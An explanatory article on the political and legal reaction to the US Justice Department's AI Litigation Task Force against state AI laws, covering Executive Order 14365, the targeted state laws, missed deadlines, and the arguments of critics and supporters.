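# Political reaction to the Justice Department's task force against state AI regulation

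## What the task force is and which state laws it was set up to challenge

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group inside the US Justice Department whose sole job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. Pam Bondi, then US attorney general, created it on 9 January 2026, after President Donald Trump ordered her to in December 2025. Congress has never passed a general law on AI. State legislatures have passed a growing number of their own, on matters from hiring software to the safety of the largest models, and the Trump administration holds that the differences between them, which it calls a "patchwork", slow American companies down. Supporters of that view in Congress had earlier tried to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, but the attempt failed in July 2025.

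### The December order, part by part

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order can direct how federal agencies use powers they already have, but it cannot repeal a state's law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints about the states: that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; that some state laws push "ideological bias" into AI models; and that some states regulate what happens outside their borders. Far fewer than fifty states had substantial AI laws. In January 2026, CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* put the number with rules for AI companies at "a handful", including Colorado, California, Utah and Texas.

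Section 2 sets a policy of keeping the United States' "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Section 3 gave the US attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws "inconsistent with" that policy. This is an odd test for litigators, because a state law can conflict with the president's policy and still be lawful. The administration can choose which laws to challenge on policy grounds alone, but it also needs a legal ground to win in court.

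Section 4 of the order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that lists "onerous" laws and those that should be referred to the task force. At a minimum, the list must include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment's protection of speech. The secretary may also use the evaluation to commend state laws that help innovation. The task force never had to wait for the list, because the order lets it challenge other laws as well as, "if appropriate", those listed. The law firm Baker Botts, however, read the order as a sequence in which Commerce identifies the laws and the task force then acts on them.

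Section 5 of the order concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for high-speed internet connections in places that lack them. The program is worth $42 billion, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), and is run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. About $21 billion remained after the administration rewrote the program's rules and states planned their construction. States can also spend BEAD money on some things other than building networks, such as the workforce training listed on NTIA's *Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* page. Officials call this "non-deployment" funding. The order required NTIA to issue a notice, also by 11 March, making states with laws on the Commerce Department's list ineligible for non-deployment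 funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The explicit ban therefore covers the leftover money, not the construction grants, and no state is ineligible unless Commerce produces a list.

Other federal agencies must review their discretionary grants, which they have some freedom to award or withhold, and decide whether they can attach similar conditions. The order sets no deadline for this review. A state that already had a conflicting AI law could then keep a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs.

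Federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law when the two conflict, because the Constitution gives federal law priority. This requires a federal law or regulation for the state law to conflict with, and there are few on AI. Sections 6 and 7 also direct two regulators to help fill this gap.

Within 90 days of Commerce publishing its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, confirmed in December 2025 that the FCC would do so and, in remarks that FedScoop reported, said the agency was "open-minded on where that goes". The FCC was already asking about preempting state AI rules in a separate inquiry into obstacles to wired broadband. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed comments in that inquiry in December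 and January, arguing that Congress never gave the agency that power.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until 11 March to explain when the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, overrides state laws about AI outputs. If a state forbids AI systems to produce results that disadvantage a protected group, a company may adjust its model to comply. In the administration's view, the adjusted answer is less truthful than the original, so giving it to customers is deceptive. The state law would then require what federal law forbids, and federal law would override it. This argument assumes that the original answer was true.

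Section 8 directs the president's special adviser for AI and crypto and his science adviser to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal law that would set one national framework and preempt conflicting state laws. Only this section contains exemptions. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (except general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the advisers may exempt other topics. These exemptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress. They don't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the exemption more broadly, with child safety "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts".

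### The memo of 9 January 2026

Bondi carried out section 3 of the order with a one-page memo to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The memo mostly quotes the order, including its statement that the task force's "sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws" that conflict with the order's policy. It also repeats the order's three grounds for challenging those laws.

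One ground for a challenge is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not discriminate against trade from other states or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. The concern with AI is that a developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so a Colorado law may change what a customer in Texas gets.

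Another ground for a challenge is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. The word "existing" limits the task force to rules already in force until Congress, the FCC or the FTC adopts new ones.

The remaining ground is a catch-all, that a law is "otherwise unlawful". Trump's version included the words "in the Attorney General's judgment", which Bondi left out. Either way, the task force may use any other legal basis the department can find, as the legal research institute LawAI pointed out in its commentary on the order. The order's remarks about compelled disclosure suggest the First Amendment as an obvious candidate.

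The memo adds details about who serves on the task force. The US attorney general or her designee chairs it, and the associate attorney general is vice chair. The members come from the offices of the deputy and associate attorneys general, from the Civil Division, which handles the government's non-criminal lawsuits, and from the Office of the Solicitor General, which argues for the government at the Supreme Court. Bondi could add others. She gave no budget or headcount and named no state laws. Todd Blanche held her office by late September 2026 (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). In November 2026, the department launched a separate body, the Super Intelligence Task Force, which Bonk (2026) described in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* as a guard against "bad actors".

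The task force must also consult four White House officials "from time to time" about which state laws warrant a challenge: Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, his top aides on economic policy and on science and technology, and the White House counsel. The memo lists them by title only. CBS News identified the AI and crypto adviser at the time, who would draw the most attention of the four, as David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist who had publicly defended the order.

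Neither document cancels any state law. Butzel's *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) and ZwillGen both advised that state AI laws remain enforceable, and ZwillGen added that only a court or Congress could change that. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do.

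### Four laws that come up as targets

The December order names one state law, Colorado's. Butzel listed the laws of Colorado, California and New York as drawing the most federal attention, and Texas usually comes up as the large Republican state with its own AI law. The descriptions below cover the laws as first enacted.

**Colorado's AI Act** (SB 24-205, 2024) applies to "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and the businesses that use these systems must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which includes unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. The businesses must also assess each system's effects and tell people when it helps decide their case.

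**California's SB 53** (2025) covers developers of the most powerful models. All must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the large ones must also publish a framework for handling "catastrophic risk", which the act ties to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The act became "a top target in Washington" as soon as Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

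**New York's RAISE Act** (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) is similar. It requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump signed his order.

**Texas's TRAIGA** (Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, 2025) bans building or using AI with the intent, for example, to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. Evidence that a system affects groups differently does not by itself prove intent. The state attorney general enforces the act.

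The order's complaints fit some of the four laws better than others. Colorado's act fits the complaint about "truthful outputs", since a company might have to adjust a model solely because of its effects, and LawAI presumed that Commerce would list it. The California and New York laws are more vulnerable to the complaint about compelled disclosure, which is nearly all they require. Their sponsors chose this approach deliberately. After the fight over SB 1047, a broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described while both laws were still bills. Illinois has since joined them, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. TRAIGA fits neither complaint well, because it avoids the impact standard that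 Trump objected to.

### Which deadlines the administration met

The Justice Department finished its task a day early, and it was the only task with a fixed date to be completed on time. The other three were due on 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on 24 April that agencies had not completed or publicly announced the Commerce list, the BEAD notice or the FTC statement. Some accounts mistakenly give the 11 March due date as the day the list came out. The FCC's 90-day period could not begin without the list. A White House official promised Axios more progress in the coming weeks and months, and Axios acknowledged that the assignments were hard for agencies trying to write novel policies that would survive in court.

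NTIA repeatedly delayed the BEAD notice. On 6 March it announced that it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). On 30 June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September the agency announced that it would spend part of the $21 billion on homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. It added that more non-deployment guidance was not imminent (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). At the end of that month, six senators, including Republicans, were still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The delay affected every state with leftover money, whether or not it had an AI law.

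The FTC proposed a policy statement, open for comment until 31 July. It applies the deception theory to Colorado's act and treats such a law as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. Colorado had already repealed the act by then, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The recommendation to Congress had no deadline, and the White House released it on 20 March. Axios called it more a four-page list of priorities than a concrete plan. The law firm Proskauer reported that the administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year. A House draft followed in June. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

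| Date | Event | Deadline in the December order |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate drops the proposed moratorium on state AI laws | |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs the December order | |
| 9 January 2026 | Bondi creates the task force | Due 10 January: met |
| 11 March 2026 | The Commerce list, BEAD notice and FTC statement fall due | All three missed |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House sends Congress its legislative framework | None set |
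| 24 April 2026 | Axios finds the three March items still outstanding | FCC clock not yet running |
| June 2026 | A House draft proposes three years of preemption | |
| July 2026 | The FTC takes comments on a proposed statement | Late, and only a proposal |
| September 2026 | NTIA releases part of the leftover BEAD money | Wider guidance still missing on 30 September |
| November 2026 | The Justice Department launches its separate Super Intelligence Task Force | |
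| Early December 2026 | Congress has passed no general preemption of state AI laws | White House target of year's end, not in the order |

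## What critics said

Most criticism of the task force came before it existed. The best-known statements were responses to the December order or, in some cases, to an earlier leaked draft or Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that he would sign such an order. When Bondi set up the task force in January, CBS News illustrated the opposition with a statement that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had issued in December. Critics were therefore mostly judging a plan, with no lawsuit or list of targets to examine. Some of their charges gained substance later, when the Justice Department took sides in actual cases.

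Critics made five charges. The charges overlap, and a single press release often contains three or four of them, but proving each one would require different facts.

### A reward to donors

Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish*, which the consumer watchdog issued on the day of the signing, contains the fullest version of this charge. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, said that big technology companies had spent "at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobby expenditures" during and since the last election cycle, and had also helped pay for Trump's inauguration and his new White House ballroom. In his view, preemption would benefit the companies by moving the decision to Washington, because they have a "headlock on the federal government" and much less power in the states. He didn't say how much of the $1.1 billion reached Trump, and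 some of it went on lobbying.

On 8 December, just after Congress had left preemption out of its annual defense bill, Markey said that Big Tech was now turning to "the politician it knows is open for business" (Office of Senator Markey, *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order*, 2025). Three days later, he called the order a return on the industry's "ample investment in Donald Trump" after "two defeats in Congress" (Common Dreams, 2025). Those defeats are hard to reconcile with Weissman's headlock, since a captured legislature would not have voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium, as the Senate did in July 2025. Markey's account, in which the industry's money influenced the president but not Congress, at least fits the votes.

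Jeff Nesbit, who ran public affairs for five federal departments and agencies, wrote the column *The Great AI Sellout* within days of the order's signing. He saw the order as part of a pattern with the Genesis Mission, a federal program that he said feeds decades of publicly funded research data into the models of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American Prospect, commenting on the draft order, called it "the payback" for the industry's support and also a chance for Trump to collect more campaign money for 2026.

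The charge that donations influenced Trump holds only if the companies gave money and wanted this policy, and Trump acted differently than he would have without the money. Financial records can show whether they gave, and the industry was open about what it wanted. The last condition is the hardest to prove, and a press release can't prove it. Trump might have opposed state AI laws anyway, since a president who dislikes regulation in general would probably sign the same order without the donations.

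The day before the signing, the columnist Dave Lee asked in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House* (2025) whether the administration's AI policy was "America First or simply Silicon Valley First". He pointed out that Sacks cited Chinese competition as the reason to override the states, while the White House worried much less about China once American companies wanted to sell their products there. If the administration sets aside its concern about China whenever that concern would cost the companies money, the companies' interests explain the policy better. This is a better argument than a donation total because it compares what the administration did in two cases. It still doesn't show that the companies bought the policy, because officials who sincerely believe that whatever helps the industry helps the country would act the same way.

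Governor Gavin Newsom of California went further than any other critic. In *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, published by his office on 11 December, he accused Trump of trying to "enrich himself and his associates" and said that Trump and Sacks "aren't making policy — they're running a con". An accusation of personal gain needs much more evidence than one about campaign money, and Newsom named no payment or investment through which the order would make Trump richer.

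Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, criticised Sacks's role on 12 December. Its technology policy lead, Liana Keesing, said that he held "direct financial stakes in multiple AI companies" and would help decide which state protections survived. She called this "an egregious conflict of interest". Her complaint depends on what Sacks owned and how much say he had over which state laws were targeted, not on donations.

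Critics' claims about David Sacks's influence went somewhat beyond what the final order supports. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (8 December 2025) attacked the leaked draft for trying to give Sacks and the White House authority to override state AI safety laws. The final order requires the task force to consult Sacks and other officials but gives him no veto. A critic whose post was carried by the National Education Policy Center still thought the final text gave Sacks "extraordinary power", though he granted that changes since the draft helped slightly. An adviser can steer a small team of lawyers without formal authority over it, so it remained unclear how much influence Sacks would have.

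Supporters, including the US Chamber of Commerce and other business lobbies, called the order a win for "small businesses", according to Common Dreams, and the order itself specifically mentions start-ups. In the same article, Jenna Sherman of the women's advocacy group UltraViolet Action said that the order "only has one group of winners: his wealthy donors in the tech sector". Both sides could be partly right. A change that spares a start-up the cost of complying with Colorado's law also spares Google, and a benefit to small firms would not show why Trump signed the order.

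### Misuse of federal lawyers

Nesbit accused Republicans of "weaponizing the Department of Justice to crush state innovation" for the sake of Silicon Valley donors. Most other critics who spoke in December were less direct, attacking the order's purpose without mentioning the lawyers who would carry it out.

The phrase covers two complaints, which need different evidence. One is that a lawyer who spends the year suing Colorado isn't working on fraud or antitrust. Judging that complaint requires knowing how many lawyers moved and what they were doing before. Nesbit gave no figures, and he probably couldn't have had any, since even Bondi's memo a month later gave no headcount.

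The other complaint is that public lawyers are doing private companies' work. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act filed by xAI, the AI company of Elon Musk, who had spent heavily to elect Trump. In August, the department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

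In December, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) that the order threatened states for protecting people from "AI-powered frauds, scams, and deepfakes". Weissman and Sherman also brought up sexual deepfakes. The Minnesota filing makes this concern look less far-fetched than it did at the time, when the only law Trump had named was about discrimination.

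Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant US attorney general, gave the department's answer when it joined the Colorado case. As quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), she said the department would "not stand on the sidelines" while states "coerce our nation's technological innovators into producing harmful products". She called laws that force "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) on AI companies illegal. If she is right about the law, this is ordinary work for federal lawyers. Any successful challenge to a regulation benefits someone who was subject to it, so the benefit alone is not evidence of wrongdoing.

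The charge depends on the legal merits and on how the department picks its cases. It would be much stronger if the department backed Trump's donors and ignored similar complaints from companies with no ties to him, or if it sued Democratic states but not Republican ones with the same kind of law. The two filings for xAI are suggestive, but xAI was also the company that had gone to court, and the department could only join existing suits. Dhillon's reason doesn't apply to Minnesota's ban on fake nudes, which has nothing to do with DEI. A fake nude is also hardly a "truthful output", so the department would need some other ground there.

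### A power grab without Congress

Elected Democrats most readily accused Trump of overreaching his power. Michael Bennet, a senator from Colorado, called the order "a dangerous overreach of power" in his office's *Bennet Statement on President Trump’s Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025), dated 16 December. Markey denounced "Trump's illegal power grab" on 17 December, when he introduced a bill to block the order, and CBS News repeated the line in January. Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025) listed ten co-sponsors of the bill, nine Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders.

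Critics argued that the president was taking a power he doesn't have, against the known wishes of Congress. They said only Congress can displace state laws by legislating, and it had considered doing so for AI and refused, in the 99–1 vote and again over the defense bill. Between the announcement and the signing, Common Dreams quoted Representative Ted Lieu of California as saying, "Executive orders cannot create law." The antitrust researcher Matthew Stoller said in the same article that Trump could just as well order it to rain.

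These criticisms are correct, but much of what they say doesn't address what the order does. It sends lawyers to ask courts to strike down state laws, and a president doesn't need new permission from Congress to go to court. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, blamed the press for the confusion. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (12 December 2025) criticized headlines announcing that Trump had "blocked" the states, which Masnick called a failed civics test. Several critics made the same mistake. Keesing said that the industry had managed "to pass a federal moratorium". Public Citizen's release opened with a warning that the order "threatens to nullify dozens of laws", but later quoted Weissman calling it "mostly bluster".

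Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, made a better argument, about money. In a press release collected by the site Capitol Releases, she called the order "illegal coercion" that tries to "hold hostage the BEAD dollars Congress provided" for broadband. Congress set the terms on which states receive that money, and the administration wants to add one about AI. Her objection would stand even if all the task force's lawsuits were proper, but not if the broadband law lets the administration add such terms. That is presumably why the order says "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

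EPIC, which had already objected to the FCC's inquiry, was still arguing on 29 November 2026 that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). According to the article, the group had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

Sacks said that the order would give the federal government "the tools necessary" to push back against the worst state rules. That is a more modest claim than the one his critics attacked, since supporters never really claimed that the order could preempt state laws alone. The order also told him to help draft a law for Congress to pass, which would have been unnecessary if Trump could preempt state laws by himself. The tools may still fail in court. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*,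 a 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, found the order at odds with the direction of recent case law.

### Hypocrisy about states' rights

Weissman called the order "a complete override of the federalist principles that Trump and MAGA claim to venerate". Nesbit found it "staggering" that a party that had championed states' rights for decades would turn against the states once they inconvenienced its donors.

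A charge of hypocrisy applies only to people who break a principle they hold, so it fits the administration's officials better than their party. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the July 2025 amendment against the moratorium with Markey and Cantwell, and nearly every Republican senator voted for it. CBS News also noted pushback from both parties.

Sacks replied that the principle of states' rights doesn't cover AI regulation. In a post on X at the time of the signing, he argued that AI is "interstate commerce", the type of activity that the framers of the Constitution meant the federal government to regulate. Someone who believes that can favor states' rights over schools and policing and still oppose fifty sets of AI rules. The position is coherent but broad, because almost anything people sell online crosses state lines, and applying the argument everywhere would leave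 little for the states to decide.

Of the critics' charges, hypocrisy is the least relevant to whether the task force is a good idea, because a hypocrite can still be right about AI. Critics also made a more useful argument about the role of states. James Steyer, the head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, made it on the day of the signing in the group's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). He called the states "laboratories of democracy" and pointed out that smoking bans and seatbelt requirements began as state laws. Newsom offered California as proof that a state can regulate AI and still lead in it. By his office's count, the state has 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies. Most of those companies predate the state's main AI laws, so their presence is weak evidence of the laws' effects.

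State attorneys general had made a similar case before the order. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, joined with Utah's Republican attorney general, Derek Brown, in November 2025 to work on AI risks. "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," Jackson said in a North Carolina Department of Justice release.

Jackson's "can't wait" is probably closer to what most of these critics believed than any doctrine about states' rights. They opposed removing state rules while there was almost nothing federal to replace them. Cantwell asked for "a bipartisan national AI framework" in the same statement in which she attacked the order. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wanted states free to act "in the meantime", until Congress got the technology right. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights warned of the gap in the title of its 2025 piece, *Trump’s Executive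 Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*. Nesbit suspected that the gap was intentional and that "single national framework" meant "no rules at all". The administration did send Congress a framework in March 2026, but it did not persuade Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut. About a week later, in his office's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*, he said that Trump "only cares about protecting the profits of his billionaire buddies".

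### Intimidation, even if the suits fail

Nesbit expected the order to "hit a brick wall in the courts" and thought the administration expected this too. He believed the aim was "to create a chilling effect now" and to frighten governors and state attorneys general into silence while the industry entrenched itself. In the *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Ben Winters, who directs the Consumer Federation of America's AI work, called the order unworkable and said it was "striving only to punish and intimidate state lawmakers". Steyer said the White House had tried to "hobble and silence our champions in the states".

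The order could deter states from regulating AI even if it is as plainly unlawful as Lieu and Markey said. A state that passes an AI law might have to pay to defend it for years, and might lose broadband money while the case runs. Matsui's complaint about "costly lawsuits" refers to this burden. The pressure would probably work best on bills that haven't passed yet and on states with small legal departments.

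Critics disagreed about whether the task force would work. Public Citizen urged states to "refuse to be cowed", and a post that the National Education Policy Center carried called the order so flawed and limited that it "shouldn't change what states are already doing". But Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Order Will Lead to GC Headaches and Legal Uncertainty* (2025), a commentary of 12 December, held that the task force gave "legal teeth" to the old complaint about too many state rules. Lawmakers in the states most at risk sounded defiant. Josh Becker, a California state senator, promised in his office's *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025) not to let "corporate interests and Washington bureaucrats" take over. Such statements may understate the task force's effect, since a legislator who had quietly dropped a bill would have had little reason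 to announce it.

ABC News reported in June that state AI rules were growing, which counts against any claim that the threat stopped states from regulating AI. The threat may still have led some sponsors to soften bills or not file them, but nobody can count those bills. Colorado did repeal the one law that Trump had named, but crediting the task force would require showing that legislators wouldn't have repealed it anyway.

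Supporters mostly met this charge by making the same accusation against the states. When Dhillon said that Colorado was trying to "coerce" AI companies, she cast the state as the bully and the federal government as the one standing up to it. Her reply leaves open whether the administration would be content to lose in court as long as legislators hesitated.

### Who made which charge

| Date | Critic | Occasion | Charges |
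|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | Ed Markey, senator | Trump announces an order | Reward to donors |
| 10 December 2025 | Dave Lee, columnist | The same announcement | Reward; states' rights |
| 11 December 2025 | Gavin Newsom, governor | The signing | Reward, as personal corruption |
| 11 December 2025 | Robert Weissman, Public Citizen | The signing | Reward; power grab; hypocrisy; intimidation |
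| 11 December 2025 | James Steyer, Common Sense Media | The signing | Reward; intimidation |
| 12 December 2025 | Liana Keesing, Issue One | The signing | Reward; conflict of interest |
| 12 December 2025 | Maria Cantwell, senator | The signing | Overbroad preemption; threats to states |
| Mid-December 2025 | Jeff Nesbit, columnist | The signing | All five |
| 16 December 2025 | Michael Bennet, senator | The signing | Power grab |
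| 17 December 2025 | Ed Markey, senator | His bill to block the order | Power grab |
| Late March 2026 | Chris Murphy, senator | The White House framework | Reward |
| 29 November 2026 | EPIC, privacy group | A year of preemption efforts | Power grab |

Every officeholder in the table is a Democrat, and most of the groups had been fighting preemption in Congress for months before Trump signed the order. They already had their arguments ready, which helps explain why they could respond to a long order within hours and sometimes described it as the moratorium they had just defeated.

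It is less clear how many people agreed with the critics. Weissman claimed that the public "overwhelmingly favors AI regulation", but people can favor regulation and still prefer that it be federal. Demand Progress said that it had led more than 250 organizations in lobbying Congress against preemption. It also cited its own poll, in which large majorities of Democratic and independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to fight a ban on state AI laws. Its summary of the poll included no result for Republicans.

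## What supporters said, and where Republicans disagreed

Most supporters wanted one set of AI rules for the whole country, and saw the task force as a way to hold the states back until Congress wrote it. David Sacks, the White House adviser, made the fullest case for this in a post on X on 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the order. Benzinga's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Supports President's 'One Rulebook' For The Technology* (2025) reported that he called the dispute "a question of jurisdiction" and denied that the order was an "AI amnesty", as the populist right called it.

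### The patchwork argument

The argument that Sacks, Trump and their allies made has five steps:

1. Many states are passing AI laws, and more will follow.
2. The laws repeat or contradict one another, and a company that sells nationwide has to meet them all.
3. Meeting them costs a start-up more, for its size, than it costs a large company.
4. With fewer start-ups and slower releases, American AI progresses more slowly.
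5. China, where one government makes the rules, pulls ahead.

The number of state AI laws depends on what counts as one. Sacks cited more than 1,200 state bills and over 100 enacted measures. He gave similar totals at the signing, adding that a quarter were in California, New York and Illinois. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, called the claim about bills "disputed". Most bills fail, so counting them is a better measure of legislators' interest than of regulatory burden. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that at least 38 states had laws on matters such as AI transparency and bias. That same month, CBS News found that only a handful had rules for AI companies. A ban on deepfakes in political advertising, for example, may count as an AI law but imposes no requirements on a start-up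 that makes tax software.

Trump complained that companies couldn't get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something", in a post quoted in Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). Taken literally, this is wrong about the best-known laws, since the Colorado, California, New York and Texas acts don't make a company seek approval before releasing a model. Duplication is a more realistic complaint. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives 72 hours. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines but still has to file twice and check two sets of definitions, which would become a real nuisance with twenty such states.

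Sacks feared something worse, "50 different AI models for 50 different states". Companies would more likely build one model that satisfies the strictest state. Michael Solon, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, made that point in *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules*, a New York Post article from around the time of the order. He compared AI to cars, where California has used the size of its market to make companies across the country follow its standards. This complaint is stronger than the one about a patchwork of state laws, and different from it. If every company follows California, the country in effect has a single rule, written by people whom only Californians elected.

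The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already made a more careful version of the argument. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published on the firm's site on 2 September, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) proposed that Congress govern the national AI market and states police harmful uses within their borders. They thought that many state bills, including some in California and New York, would impose costs on other states that far outweighed the benefits at home. On this view, a state could ban a harmful use of AI but not tell developers how to build it.

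The start-up argument rests on fixed costs, since a legal review costs about the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Thierer cited a forecast that Colorado's act would cost more than 30,000 jobs, and quoted Governor Jared Polis, who signed the act, on its "complex compliance regime." The argument is strongest against that act, which reached ordinary businesses that use AI for hiring or lending. It is much weaker against California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most powerful models, because few start-ups build those. Hendrix pointed out that the White House added the phrase "particularly for start-ups" between the leaked draft of the order and the signed version.

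Supporters compared AI with the early internet to argue that regulation slows progress. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said at the signing ceremony that the US and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 percent larger. According to the transcript quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, he credited tech and the shale revolution, and praised President Bill Clinton's "light touch" toward the internet. Internet policy didn't cause the shale revolution, so the comparison can't tell us how much of the gap came from light regulation. Solon used the Clinton example better, noting that Congress passed the Telecommunications Act in 1996, which put interstate service under federal control. The act is a real precedent for a light national standard,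 but one set by Congress rather than by executive order.

Supporters said the order was urgent because of competition with China. Cruz posted on 9 December that people who opposed it "would cede ground to China". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told reporters at the signing that AI was "pass/fail versus China". Trump said that the United States was winning "by a lot". State laws had evidently not ended that lead yet, though supporters could fairly reply that the main ones had barely begun to apply. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's was due to follow in 2027.

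Some of what supporters said about China was mistaken. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, but Solon's article, as summarized in The Week's *Trump vs. states*, said it has "no restrictions at all impeding development". At the signing, Trump gave a different explanation for China's advantage, saying it is "unified because they have one vote", President Xi Jinping's. If unity is the advantage, a strict federal law would provide it as well as a lenient one. The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports a national standard, but supporters need a separate argument for making it "minimally burdensome".

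### What Bondi took from the order

The Justice Department memo of 9 January 2026 added no evidence for any of these steps. Bondi quoted the order's main sentence on the subject, that state-by-state regulation "by definition creates a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", including the phrase about start-ups. She also repeated that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

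Bondi's memo omits the complaint about ideological bias, the passage about a race with adversaries, and Trump's promise to work with Congress. In the text that the Federal Register (2025) printed, Trump justified action against the states as necessary "until such a national standard exists". The memo does not mention that the task force was meant to be a stopgap.

### The argument about ideological bias

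Supporters' other main argument is that some state laws make AI less truthful. Trump wrote in the order that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Sacks made the same complaint about Colorado, California and Illinois.

Suppose a bank's model accurately predicts who will repay a loan, and it turns down one group more often than another. If the law makes the bank liable for the difference, the bank may adjust the model to shrink the gap, and its predictions may get worse. In that case, the supporters are right that the law trades accuracy for equal results. But a model trained on past decisions can also learn past discrimination, and then an adjustment could make it more accurate. Which case is more common depends on the particular systems, and neither Trump's order nor Sacks's post included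 an example of one.

Sacks's example was "black George Washington", a reference to the historically inaccurate images that Google's Gemini model produced in early 2024. The episode shows that a company can distort a model's output in pursuit of diversity, but it's a poor example of a state forcing a company to do so. Google made those design choices itself, months before Colorado's governor signed the AI Act.

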